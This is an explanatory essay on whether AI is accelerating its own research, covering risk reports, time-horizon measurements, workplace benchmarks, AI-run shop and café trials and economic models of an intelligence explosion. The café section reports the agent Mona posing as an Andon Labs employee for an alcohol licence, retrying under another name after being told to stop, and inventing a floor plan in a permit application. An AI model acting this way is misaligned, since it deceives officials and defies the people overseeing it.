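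METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one understated how much AI was speeding up research. A company about to sell shares has a reason to exaggerate its speed, but Anthropic also has a reason to understate it. Its safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, defined as progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judges from METR's report that it already has. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR separately calls it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed Anthropic's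 early-warning threshold, while agreeing that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal capability index had risen steadily. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

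A month later, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International reports his comments, from an interview published on 29 November, in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The lab may have changed in between, but both statements could also be true of the same month. If improvements keep getting harder to find, a lab may need more and more help from AI just to hold a steady pace. AI would then be a major factor in gains that come no faster than before.

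The October statement deserves more weight than the interview because it rests on a measured index, while the interview included no figure for AI's contribution. The statement is also relevant to the dispute about Anthropic, because both companies have AI write most of their code but only Anthropic measured a doubling. Anthropic may have better agents, or its researchers may use them better. Part of the doubling may also have come from money and from catching up with rivals, as one would expect from Imas and Garicano's analysis and Naam's reading of the public record.

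### Sixteen minutes or several hours

Google, like OpenAI, has published a chart of AI's success rate by task length. Naam calculates from the two charts that AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Converting the models' scores on Epoch's index into time horizons gives roughly six hours for Google and nine for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long. Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the METR trend would predict, and concludes that the well-known charts badly mislead people about AI in real research.

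The METR and OpenAI figures come from very different procedures. METR picks its tasks and times people on most of them. OpenAI's tasks are whatever its researchers gave an agent that day, and their lengths are estimates because nobody timed a person doing them. In the September data, OpenAI left out every session whose outcome the classifier labelled uncertain, and a session could count as a success even if a person had helped. OpenAI's sample leans towards tasks that researchers thought worth delegating, which excludes trivial and plainly hopeless ones.

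Some of the gap comes from whose working time is measured. An insider can be up to ten times as fast as the newcomers METR hires, so if OpenAI's estimates describe an insider, the same task can look up to ten times shorter. Even after correcting for the full factor of ten, OpenAI's figure is about three times too short and Google's about four times. With a doubling every four months, these shortfalls amount to a lag of seven or eight months.

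Much of the remaining difference comes from the choice of an 80% success rate. Some requests fail for reasons unrelated to their length, such as a vague or impossible request or a broken tool. Naam's 16 minutes already includes an upward correction for this to what OpenAI reports, and Naam maintains that the uncertainty doesn't change the overall conclusions much. But the 80% horizon is extremely sensitive to the size of the correction. The table starts from Mythos Preview's curve, with horizons of 16 hours at 50% and four hours at 80%, and adds a fixed share of tasks that fail whatever their length.

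| Tasks that fail whatever their length | Horizon at 80% success | Horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 hours | 16 hours |
| 10% | 2 hours | 13 hours |
| 15% | 1 hour | 11 hours |
| 19% | 12 minutes | 10 hours |

If 20% of requests failed for reasons unrelated to task length, the model could not reach 80% success on a task of any length. So the same model could have a horizon of a few minutes in OpenAI's logs and several hours on METR's chart if nearly a fifth of everyday requests fail for such reasons. These numbers are only illustrative, because they apply one model's curve to another company's work. But they suggest that an 80% horizon from workplace logs depends as much on how well people and agents understand each other as on how long a task the agent can sustain.

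The failures are still real, because researchers do write vague requests and an agent that cannot handle them is less useful. Test scores can overstate agents' abilities in another way. In a study listed among METR's *Notes*, maintainers of open-source projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed a popular benchmark's automated tests.

Naam's finding on growth is harder to explain by such failures, because a constant share of them would shorten the horizon without slowing its growth. A growing share would slow it. In the table, an increase from 10% to 15% halves the 80% horizon, enough to cancel a full doubling in ability. OpenAI did report in September that its researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks, which are the hardest to specify. Four months is also a short period for measuring a trend. By running each new model on the same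 set of past requests, OpenAI could tell whether its agents had improved that slowly or its researchers had started asking for more.

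## AI in ordinary work: trials of whole jobs and effects on the economy

AI research is an unusual job because the people who do it also build the tools. Researchers have tested AI on other work in trials that range from single documents to a café with real customers.

*APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark for professional services, asked people with an average of 10.8 years' experience how they spent their time. Core activities took 47% of it, and the rest went on learning, administration, communications, meetings and unproductive time. The non-core time limits how much AI can raise output, as it does in AI research. Even if AI did all the core work instantly, output per hour would not quite double. In practice the gain would be larger, because some meetings about that work would no longer be needed.

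### GDPval: short professional tasks

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, tests AI on the core work of 44 occupations. These are the mainly digital occupations with the largest total wages in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, each with a request, usually some reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. A task takes an expert about seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other experts from the same occupation compared the AI's version with the human one without being told which was which, and spent over an hour on each comparison.

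Claude Opus 4.1 did best in that first round, with experts rating 47.6% of its work as good as or better than the human version. Wiblin reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that by July 2026, the chance that a grader would prefer the human's work to Claude Fable 5's was under 5%. But the graders in the later comparison were AI systems. OpenAI's automated grader had agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Wiblin thinks a human panel might be less generous to the models, but points out that less than a year earlier the AI graders had preferred the human work.

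The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis now runs the same 220 tasks with models that can browse the web and run programs, according to its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*. It ranks them by Elo, a chess rating system in which the gap between two scores predicts how often one player beats the other. The previous version of the scale put human experts at about 1,000, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, and in July *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* gave that model a score of 1,861. By the standard Elo formula, that gap predicts that the model wins more than 99% of comparisons with human experts. Artificial Analysis has since set the scale relative to another AI model.

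AI now wins on these tasks by a wide margin, even if AI graders exaggerate the margin. But each task comes with everything the worker needs to know. GDPval excludes work that depends on unwritten knowledge, a company's own software or talking to other people, and the model gets one attempt and cannot ask questions. When Patwardhan and colleagues supplied less context, the models did worse.

### Vending-Bench 2: a simulated business

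Running a business takes a long series of decisions that depend on one another. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that mainly tests models for AI companies before release, simulates this in Vending-Bench. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* explains that a model runs an imaginary vending-machine business, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers, and that Andon Labs repeats the simulation hundreds of times. In the second version, each model starts with $500. Wiblin reports that models finished with about $1,000 in mid-2025 and about $10,000 a year later, while Andon Labs thinks a good human player could make more than $60,000. If the models' results grew tenfold again over the following year, they would pass that mark in the spring of 2027.

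The human figure, though, depends on an odd strategy of talking suppliers down until the stock is almost free, then selling only high-margin items such as family-sized bags of Doritos. Models miss this because they don't consider the game as a whole and work out how to win it, which is a real weakness in a manager. But some recent models also score lower because their developers trained them to avoid cutthroat tactics. A low score can therefore reflect either limited ability or trained restraint, and we can't tell which from the profit figure alone.

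### AA-Briefcase: a month of office work, in pieces

Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) introduced a test that is closer to an office job. Its 91 tasks are spread over four multi-week projects in data science, product management, banking operations and industrial strategy. The model has to find what it needs among nearly 2,000 files, including more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages, some of which contradict each other. Graders check each piece of work against a list of requirements and compare its analysis and presentation with another model's.

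At the launch in June 2026, the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on 3% of the tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model scored above 50%. The stronger models passed about 55% of the checks that required only the instructions, and about 40% of those that required five or more files. They most often failed by leaving out a requirement, sometimes one buried in the files.

Models have improved since. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) put that model 146 points ahead of Fable 5 in July, with each task costing $17.79 and taking 36 minutes. Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September, leads the current ranking in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, 158 points above Opus 5. In an ordinary Elo system that lead would mean winning about 71% of comparisons, though this score also counts the checklist. The ranking only compares models with each other, so it can't show how close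 they are to a competent employee. The 3% is also hard to judge without a human score, since a busy consultant would miss some requirements too.

Wiblin overstates the test by describing it as a full month of work. Models do each task in a separate run and do not carry over their own earlier submissions. An early mistake therefore can't affect later tasks, and the model never has to remember commitments it made to colleagues.

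### A real shop and a real café

The AI Village, a real-world trial, gives groups of models practical goals. The agents have raised $2,000 for charity and organised an event in a San Francisco park that 23 people attended. Wiblin calls their record thin and says they spend too much time planning.

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened two businesses managed by AI. A lead agent acts as chief executive, other agents handle purchasing, customers and logistics, and people do the physical work (Fortune, 2026).

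Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, sells books, candles, food and greeting cards. Its AI agent, Luna, runs on Anthropic's Claude models. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000, a company card and instructions to turn a profit. Luna chose the stock, advertised for staff and interviewed about 20 people by video call with its camera off.

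After five months, the shop run by the AI agent Luna had just over $60,000 left, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). The shop had taken in about $20,000, and Andon Labs had to pay Anthropic about the same amount for the AI. Five months' rent was $37,500, almost as much as the balance fell, so the AI bill was probably paid from a different account. If so, the real loss is closer to $60,000 than $40,000. High rent explains much of the loss, but Luna also priced a $25 book at $48.

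Luna, an AI bot put in charge of a shop with three employees, is a lenient manager. It approved every request for time off, even when that left nobody to open the shop, and answered 27 late arrivals with some form of "no worries", according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. It also posted one employee's salary in a public channel. Kaia Rivera, who works there, said, "I have to boss the boss more than in a normal situation."

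In August the shop made news when Andon Labs fired a worker on the recommendation of Luna, its AI. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it, and it recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs' staff prompted it to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the worker was still suitable. People at the company reviewed the decision before carrying it out. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. Andon Labs has also had to step in several times because Luna did not reliably follow labour law.

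The Stockholm café had a smaller budget, a little over $21,000, and an agent called Mona that at first ran on Google's Gemini. Mona was good at setting the business up. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) says it handled electricity and internet contracts, job advertisements, a permit for outdoor seating and accounts with wholesalers. Wiblin adds that Mona invented the floor plan in the seating application. It also posed as an Andon Labs employee to seek an alcohol licence and, when told to stop, tried again under another employee's name.

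Daily ordering went worse. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, recounts that Mona bought 120 eggs for a café with no stove, 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, and 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once. When an old order drops out of the window, Mona no longer has a record of it.

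Andon Labs later moved Mona to a newer OpenAI model, but the café still loses money. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days the AI costs at least as much as the café takes in. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI* (2026) gives a reason. Over the summer, Mona stopped ordering pastries and fresh food after seeing that the café was throwing away unsold pastries. Customers who come at lunchtime find little to eat except wrapped chocolate balls, and they leave.

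Two businesses are a very small sample, and Andon Labs did not open a similar shop under a human manager for comparison. Wiblin points out that most new cafés run by people also fail. The company changed models along the way, which makes it hard to tell whether newer ones manage better, and its staff corrected some mistakes that would otherwise have done more harm. Still, bad luck does not explain failures such as a forgotten policy or an empty counter. Both agents were much better at steps with a definite end, such as getting a permit or hiring a barista, than at keeping a plan going for months. Wiblin says that if such shops ever competed successfully with shops run by people, it would be a strong sign that AI was close to doing whole jobs.

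### Why messy work may lag

The likely explanation is that reinforcement learning depends on fast, checkable feedback. Wiblin reports that METR and others regard such feedback as the best single predictor of where AI improves fastest. A café's monthly accounts give twelve results a year, each affected by weather, rent and competition as well as the manager's choices, so even afterwards nobody can be sure which decision was right. AI companies also have reason to put coding first, because it sells well and speeds up their research.

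Whether this holds back human-level AI depends on how well skill transfers from clean tasks to messy ones. If it transfers well, more training on code and mathematics might be enough to produce a capable shop manager. Otherwise, AI could become a superhuman programmer but remain a mediocre manager for years. Wiblin knows of no published measurement of this transfer, though the companies may have tested it privately.

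Whether the gap is widening is also disputed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on work that can be checked and on open-ended work. Their project CRUX tests agents on long, messy tasks. In its first results, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the papers agents produced when attempting open-ended AI research. That is good evidence of a gap, but showing that it is growing would require running the same kind of test on several generations of models. Vending-Bench comes closest to doing this. Its scores rose about tenfold in a year, and METR's time horizon has lately grown almost as fast. But Vending-Bench measures dollars and METR measures hours, so comparing their growth rates cannot show whether the gap is widening.

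Checklists like the one in AA-Briefcase might themselves narrow the gap. They turn part of a messy job into something a computer can score thousands of times, as reinforcement learning requires.

### What businesses pay for

Businesses are already buying a great deal of AI. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew at an annualised rate of 700% in the first half of 2026, Wiblin reports. Anthropic's May revenue, multiplied by 12, was $47 billion. Its gross margin on running models rose from 38% to over 70% in the year to May, so it was not winning these sales by charging less than the cost of running the models. Renting an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, cost 50% more in July than in December 2025, even though the world's supply of compute roughly triples every year.

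These figures make it very hard to argue that AI is useless, but they are a poor guide to the future. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing at its early 2026 rate, it would exceed the world's present GDP in early 2028, which cannot happen.

Revenue doesn't show that AI can do whole jobs either, since a company may pay a lot for a tool that helps its programmers with part of their work. Redwood Research found that AI costs about 3% of what a person would on METR's software tasks, and that this share has stayed about the same as the tasks have grown longer. In the Stockholm café, the AI bill is often higher than the day's sales. AI can be very cheap for well-defined work and still cost too much to manage a business with ten customers a day.

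Broader statistics on adoption, productivity and employment change more slowly. Patwardhan and colleagues call them "lagging indicators", since a new technology can take years or decades to spread while companies and regulators adapt. Employment is especially hard to interpret. A company may stop hiring office workers because of AI, high interest rates or too much hiring a few years earlier, and these causes cannot be separated using the total number of jobs. Weak effects across the economy are therefore only slight evidence against human-level AI arriving soon. They are better evidence of how long its effects might take to appear.

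### The argument that people and organisations set the pace

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor built a general theory on that delay in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. The paper compares AI to electricity and the internet and rejects the idea that AI is a separate species. They argue that in safety-critical fields, widespread use trails invention by decades. By "normal" they do not mean weak or dull. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they warned that readers who accepted the theory because GPT-5 had disappointed them might not have understood it.

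*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, written with Rishi Bommasani to announce a new research organisation, gives the latest version of this view. It describes advanced AI as a transformative technology and predicts that its abilities will keep improving quickly. But it argues that how quickly people and organisations change will limit the speed of society's transformation more than progress in capability will. It also argues that institutions provide stability in the meantime but need serious reform.

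In their essay, Kapoor and colleagues sort opinions by whether a person takes AI's potential seriously and whether they take seriously the obstacles between a new ability and its effects. They argue that many AI chief executives take the potential seriously but ignore the obstacles, as do some of the industry's strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing the technology down. Other people see the obstacles but treat present institutions as fixed and try to fit AI around them. Kapoor and colleagues think too few people take both the potential and the obstacles seriously.

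Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. An enthusiast expects superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly, while a sceptic replies that clinical trials would still take years because of regulation and the need to protect patients. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptic about the obstacle, but think the sceptic should also ask what prevents drug testing by computer simulation and how regulators could change their procedures without giving up safety.

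"AGI is not a milestone", an earlier essay listed in Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance*, argued that no threshold of capability will bring sudden effects. On this view, the date of AGI matters less than people suppose.

### Slow outside, fast inside

The strongest reply is that nearly all of this holds for hospitals, banks and cafés but not for AI companies. Recursive self-improvement requires AI to do only one occupation, AI research, in a few companies that write their own rules. These companies don't need a regulator's approval to let an agent run an experiment, and their staff know the tools better than anyone. OpenAI's agents overtook its staff in hours worked within one summer, which is less time than a hospital would take to choose a supplier. Slow adoption elsewhere is therefore weak evidence of how soon AI companies could automate their own research, or of how capable the resulting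 systems would be when they reached everyone else.

This reply does not remove the doubt about messy work. An AI company can adopt an agent overnight, but the agent still has to choose good research questions, and CRUX's reviewers rejected the research they saw. Kapoor and colleagues also take the possibility of AI automating AI research seriously, and plan to test it repeatedly as models improve. The two sides therefore disagree less about what happens inside the companies than about what happens afterwards. People who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle have to explain how it would shorten a trial that must follow patients for five years, while Kapoor and colleagues have to explain why a far more capable system would not find ways around many slower procedures, perhaps through the simulated drug tests they want.

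Delays within organisations also hold back AI's benefits more reliably than its harms. A hospital needs approval before it uses a new system on patients, but a criminal can use one to break into computers without approval. Kapoor and colleagues want a range of defences against such risks, and say the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from damage that AI helps to cause.

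## Models of AI that improves AI: why progress might speed up or stall

The forecasts that expect human-level AI soonest assume that AI companies will automate their own research and that progress will then speed up by itself. The idea goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than people could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that progress could slow down even if machines did all the research, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last, or because the research might run short of something else it needed, such as chips.

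Most of the theory concerns software, which here means everything in AI except chips, including algorithms, data, code and training methods. A company can use a better algorithm almost at once, while building a chip factory takes years. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, discuss a "software-driven" explosion, in which AI compresses years of progress into months or less through software alone. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of neural networks, as well as Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

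### The work that AI does not speed up

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and AI does 80 of them ten times as fast. Those 80 hours shrink to eight, the other 20 stay as they were, and the project takes 28 hours, so it goes about 3.6 times as fast. In general, if AI speeds up a share f of the work by a factor s, the whole speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

With f = 0.8, even infinitely fast AI leaves 20 hours of work, so the speed-up can never exceed five.

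Anthropic's own count gives a rough idea of f. By that count, which Chan and colleagues cite, agents completed 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. If that work took no time and AI helped with nothing else, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. METR estimates that AI has made progress at Anthropic about 1.8 times as fast. On the same assumptions, 44% of the work would have to take no time to produce that speedup. If both figures are right, much of the gain must come from work that people and AI do together.

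The formula assumes fixed proportions, so extra coding can't make up for a missing decision. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a more flexible version, in which researchers can partly replace one kind of work with another. How easily they can do so is called the elasticity of substitution. If it is zero, they can't do so at all, and automating 80% of tasks gives the same ceiling of five. At 0.61, a value Tadepalli takes from an Epoch AI model, the ceiling is about 62. Kwa suggests that researchers now run many quick experiments where they once thought hard about one, which is a reason to think the elasticity is well above zero.

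### When each improvement helps to make the next

Feedback begins when faster research produces better AI, which speeds up the research again. Let r be the number of times software quality doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Assume that AI does all the research, and that doubling software quality doubles the AI labour available on the same chips, for example because each AI researcher needs half as much compute to run. Davidson and Houlden make the same assumption in a model for Forethought, a research organisation.

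If r = 1.2, total research effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/1.2), or 1.78, to double the software. Each doubling therefore needs 1.78 times as much new effort as the one before. But the AI workforce is twice as large, so the work takes 1.78 / 2 = 0.89 times as long. If one doubling takes 12 months, the next takes 10.7 and the one after that 9.5.

With r = 0.7, each doubling needs 2.69 times as much new effort as the one before. The workforce only doubles, so each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the last: 12, 16 and then 22 months. With r = 1, the effort needed and the workforce both double, so the pace stays the same.

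With r = 1.2, the equations give infinitely many doublings within 110 months. That is impossible, and Chan and colleagues expect r to fall below 1 eventually as software nears physical limits. Nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

### Estimates of r

Researchers usually estimate r by taking a period in which software and research effort both grew steadily, and dividing software's growth rate by that of research effort. Tadepalli pools four estimates of how fast AI software has become more efficient and gets 1.33 doublings a year. Staff at the leading companies doubled 1.24 times a year, which gives an r of 1.07.

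Others have applied similar methods to several fields. Eth and Davidson did so in work for Forethought, followed by Davidson and Houlden. Ho and Whitfill published estimates with Epoch AI, and Erdil and colleagues studied chess programs.

| Estimate | Based on | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of software | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
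| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Tadepalli | AI efficiency and company staff | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. The measures of effort are also crude. Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in a field, so they left out anyone whose work in a neighbouring field helped.

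Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's averages to calculate what would happen after full automation if no other bottleneck appeared. The first doubling would take 4.5 months, and each later one would take 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as it is today, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

That timing also depends on how much faster progress becomes when the number of researchers doubles. The averages imply that the pace more than doubles, but Tadepalli assumes that it at most doubles, since people duplicate each other's work. If the pace exactly doubles and r stays at about 1.4, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months.

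Tadepalli also separates how efficiently AI uses compute on the tasks it can already do from the share of research tasks it can do. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit progress. If only the share of tasks grows, the same compute is spread over more tasks without adding any AI workers. Tadepalli estimates the share from METR's time horizons and calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. This assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer, but METR's results show a much less clear cutoff.

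In 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from published ranges, an explosion occurred 49% of the time. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion. The simulations are more useful for finding which input matters most. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

### How far research is from the threshold

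Cunningham and colleagues ask how much each point gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index, their measure of AI ability, must raise research productivity for progress to keep accelerating with no extra people or chips. In their rough calibration, doubling research effort doubles the software's efficiency (r = 1), which raises the index by about 4.5 points. To sustain this feedback loop, those 4.5 points must double research effort again, or roughly 15% per point.

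Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Even if AI made Anthropic's researchers four times as productive over that period, as staff reported for Mythos Preview, their productivity rose 9% per point. A 15% gain per point would have made them about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also think the gain per point is rising, so an average over more than a year could understate the current gain.

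METR found that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast, but this does not show that the company has crossed the threshold. Anthropic was also adding staff and compute, and self-sustaining acceleration would continue without such additions. In a July note on the economists' paper, METR (2026) calls the effect of better AI on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain link. The note's two writers, who also co-wrote the paper, list several reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out, find none of them overwhelming, and conclude that they cannot rule out a long and rapid one.

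### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates a leading company's progress in much more detail. The group is best known for its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*. The model's simulations run through three stages.

The first ends with an Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a leading project's entire coding staff. The modellers extend METR's time-horizon trend to the length they think such a system would need. They bend the trend down for slower growth in compute and staff, and up for the help AI gives to research. They also let doublings get easier at longer horizons, reasoning that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have no finite horizon.

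METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises that last choice because it alone can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Its model avoids the problem by using more direct measures, such as how much AI speeds up work, but it treats coding and research judgement as one skill.

The AI Futures Project's second stage covers "research taste", the group's term for judgement in choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. It ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, whose judgement matches the best human researcher's and which makes all human researchers at the company unnecessary.

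In the third stage, AI improves itself. A Superintelligent AI Researcher exceeds the company's best researcher by twice the gap between that person and the median researcher. The next milestone is an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last is superintelligence, which exceeds the best people by twice the gap between them and the median professional. The modellers translate skill at AI research into these general abilities very roughly.

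More coding helps less and less in this model, because the company runs out of compute for experiments. Progress can still keep accelerating if AI's judgement about which experiments to run improves faster than ideas get harder to find. With the settings of Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, and only judgement improving, each doubling is shorter than the last in 38% of simulations, but takes 20% longer than the last in the median case. The simulated company can still reach superintelligence as its compute grows, but more slowly.

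The group's earlier model, built for *AI 2027*, predicted that an AI better than the best human coders would arrive about five years sooner than the new model does. About two of those years came from overestimating how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding, partly because of a bug and partly because the model did not properly account for ideas getting harder to find. Another year came from leaving out the compute that experiments need. The earlier date therefore depended heavily on leaving out bottlenecks. The modellers say that only some of the new model's settings are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. They also use their judgement to adjust its results before giving their own forecasts.

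### Experiments need compute

Researchers test ideas by training models, which takes chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 was used for experiments and 10% for final training runs. Chan and colleagues calculate that one company's chips could run the equivalent of at least two million top researchers if expert-level AI cost no more to run than today's systems. Without more chips for experiments, most of these AI researchers might be unable to test their ideas.

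In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Davidson applies a standard economic formula to this objection. With one common setting, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by a factor of only about 30. That limit is three times the speed-up in Chan and colleagues' calculation.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to study whether researchers can make up for a shortage of compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period. If the companies responded by buying far more compute per employee, then compute and labor can substitute for each other. On that reading, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, and anything above 1 means that researchers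 can make up for the shortage.

But the largest models grew so fast that the cost of an experiment at close to full size rose faster than salaries. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments of that size instead of raw compute, the elasticity fell to about zero, which means that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The data cannot show which reading is right. There are only 27 observations, and their research compute figures are a guess. They assume a third of training compute for every company and year, based on one news report about OpenAI, which is hard to reconcile with the estimate that 90% went on experiments.

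Eth and Davidson argue in reply that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If researchers can test ideas on models of a fixed size, doubling efficiency lets them run twice as many experiments as well as twice as many AI researchers. This argument fails if experiments have to grow with the largest models, because better algorithms also let companies train larger models, so the number of near-full-size experiments stays the same. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from much smaller ones, and AI might get better at this or choose its experiments more carefully. Chan and colleagues say that settling the question will take more data, much of it available only inside the AI companies.

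Training time could also hold research back. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, the tenth doubling would take about 12 days, but a leading training run can take three months or more. A company could keep refining one model instead of training new ones, but it's unclear how much improvement that would bring.

### Ideas get harder to find

Maintaining a steady rate of progress in farming, drug development and computer chips has taken more and more researchers. AI researchers have already made some easy gains that can't be repeated, such as removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from.

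People who expect an explosion reply that r already accounts for this, because it measures how much software improved while ideas were getting harder to find. If r is above 1, the AI workforce would grow faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas.

But the estimates behind that reply come from years when companies were also adding compute very quickly, and some ideas help mainly in large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms became 2.5 times as efficient each year for the largest models (1.3 doublings) but only 1.5 times as efficient for small ones (0.6 doublings). If research effort grew equally fast in both cases, r would be less than half as high for small models. So r could be well below its historical value if compute stopped growing.

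Most estimates also err in the other direction. They leave out improvements made after pre-training, which have been the larger source of recent gains. They treat a better AI as equivalent to more copies of the existing one, which would understate the value of an AI that has better ideas.

Progress could also speed up, but only briefly. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, AI can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts, in which AI rapidly improves the parts of the work it is good at until the other parts limit progress. Data may become one of those limits. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present pace of progress. The main substitute, practice with automatic checking, works best on well-defined tasks.

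### Research judgement may stay with people

In the economists' standard model, enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds that implausible because it would mean that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Millions of AI systems doing research with mediocre judgement might therefore add much less than you would expect from their number.

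Anthropic has tested Claude's judgement by comparing Claude's research decisions with those of Anthropic researchers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the 2025 models. This quick improvement weakens the view that judgement is beyond AI. But choosing a project's next step is easier to check than deciding which project deserves two years of work, and according to OpenAI's logs, its researchers still make most of the high-level plans.

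In Tadepalli's model, AI never automates all research, but progress can still accelerate if the human share shrinks fast enough. The calculation treats the remaining work as longer versions of tasks that AI already does. If choosing a research direction is a different skill, longer time horizons would not reduce that part of the work. Wiblin thinks important, messy tasks in AI research could lag behind coding by many years.

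Progress might then speed up only in narrow abilities, such as making algorithms run faster, while AI's broader skills improved at the old pace. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration. The speedup could still spread to those broader skills if AI found a way to learn new skills from far fewer examples.

### Chips and money around 2030

The software models hold compute fixed, but adding compute has driven much of the progress so far. Tadepalli uses an estimate that software accounts for 46% of the growth in METR's time horizons and compute for the rest. If compute stopped growing and nothing else changed, a horizon that now doubles every 131 days would take about 285 days to double.

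The world's compute triples each year, but Wiblin reports that the number of machines that print advanced chips grows by only about 20%. Money is a limit too. Wiblin puts the industry's investment at about $600 billion in 2026. The price of compute fell by about 30% a year over the past decade. At that rate, tripling compute each year would require spending to grow about 2.1 times annually, reaching about $12 trillion in 2030, or roughly a tenth of current world output. Unless AI is earning a large part of the world's income by then, growth in compute will probably have to slow. Local opposition could slow it sooner, since at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

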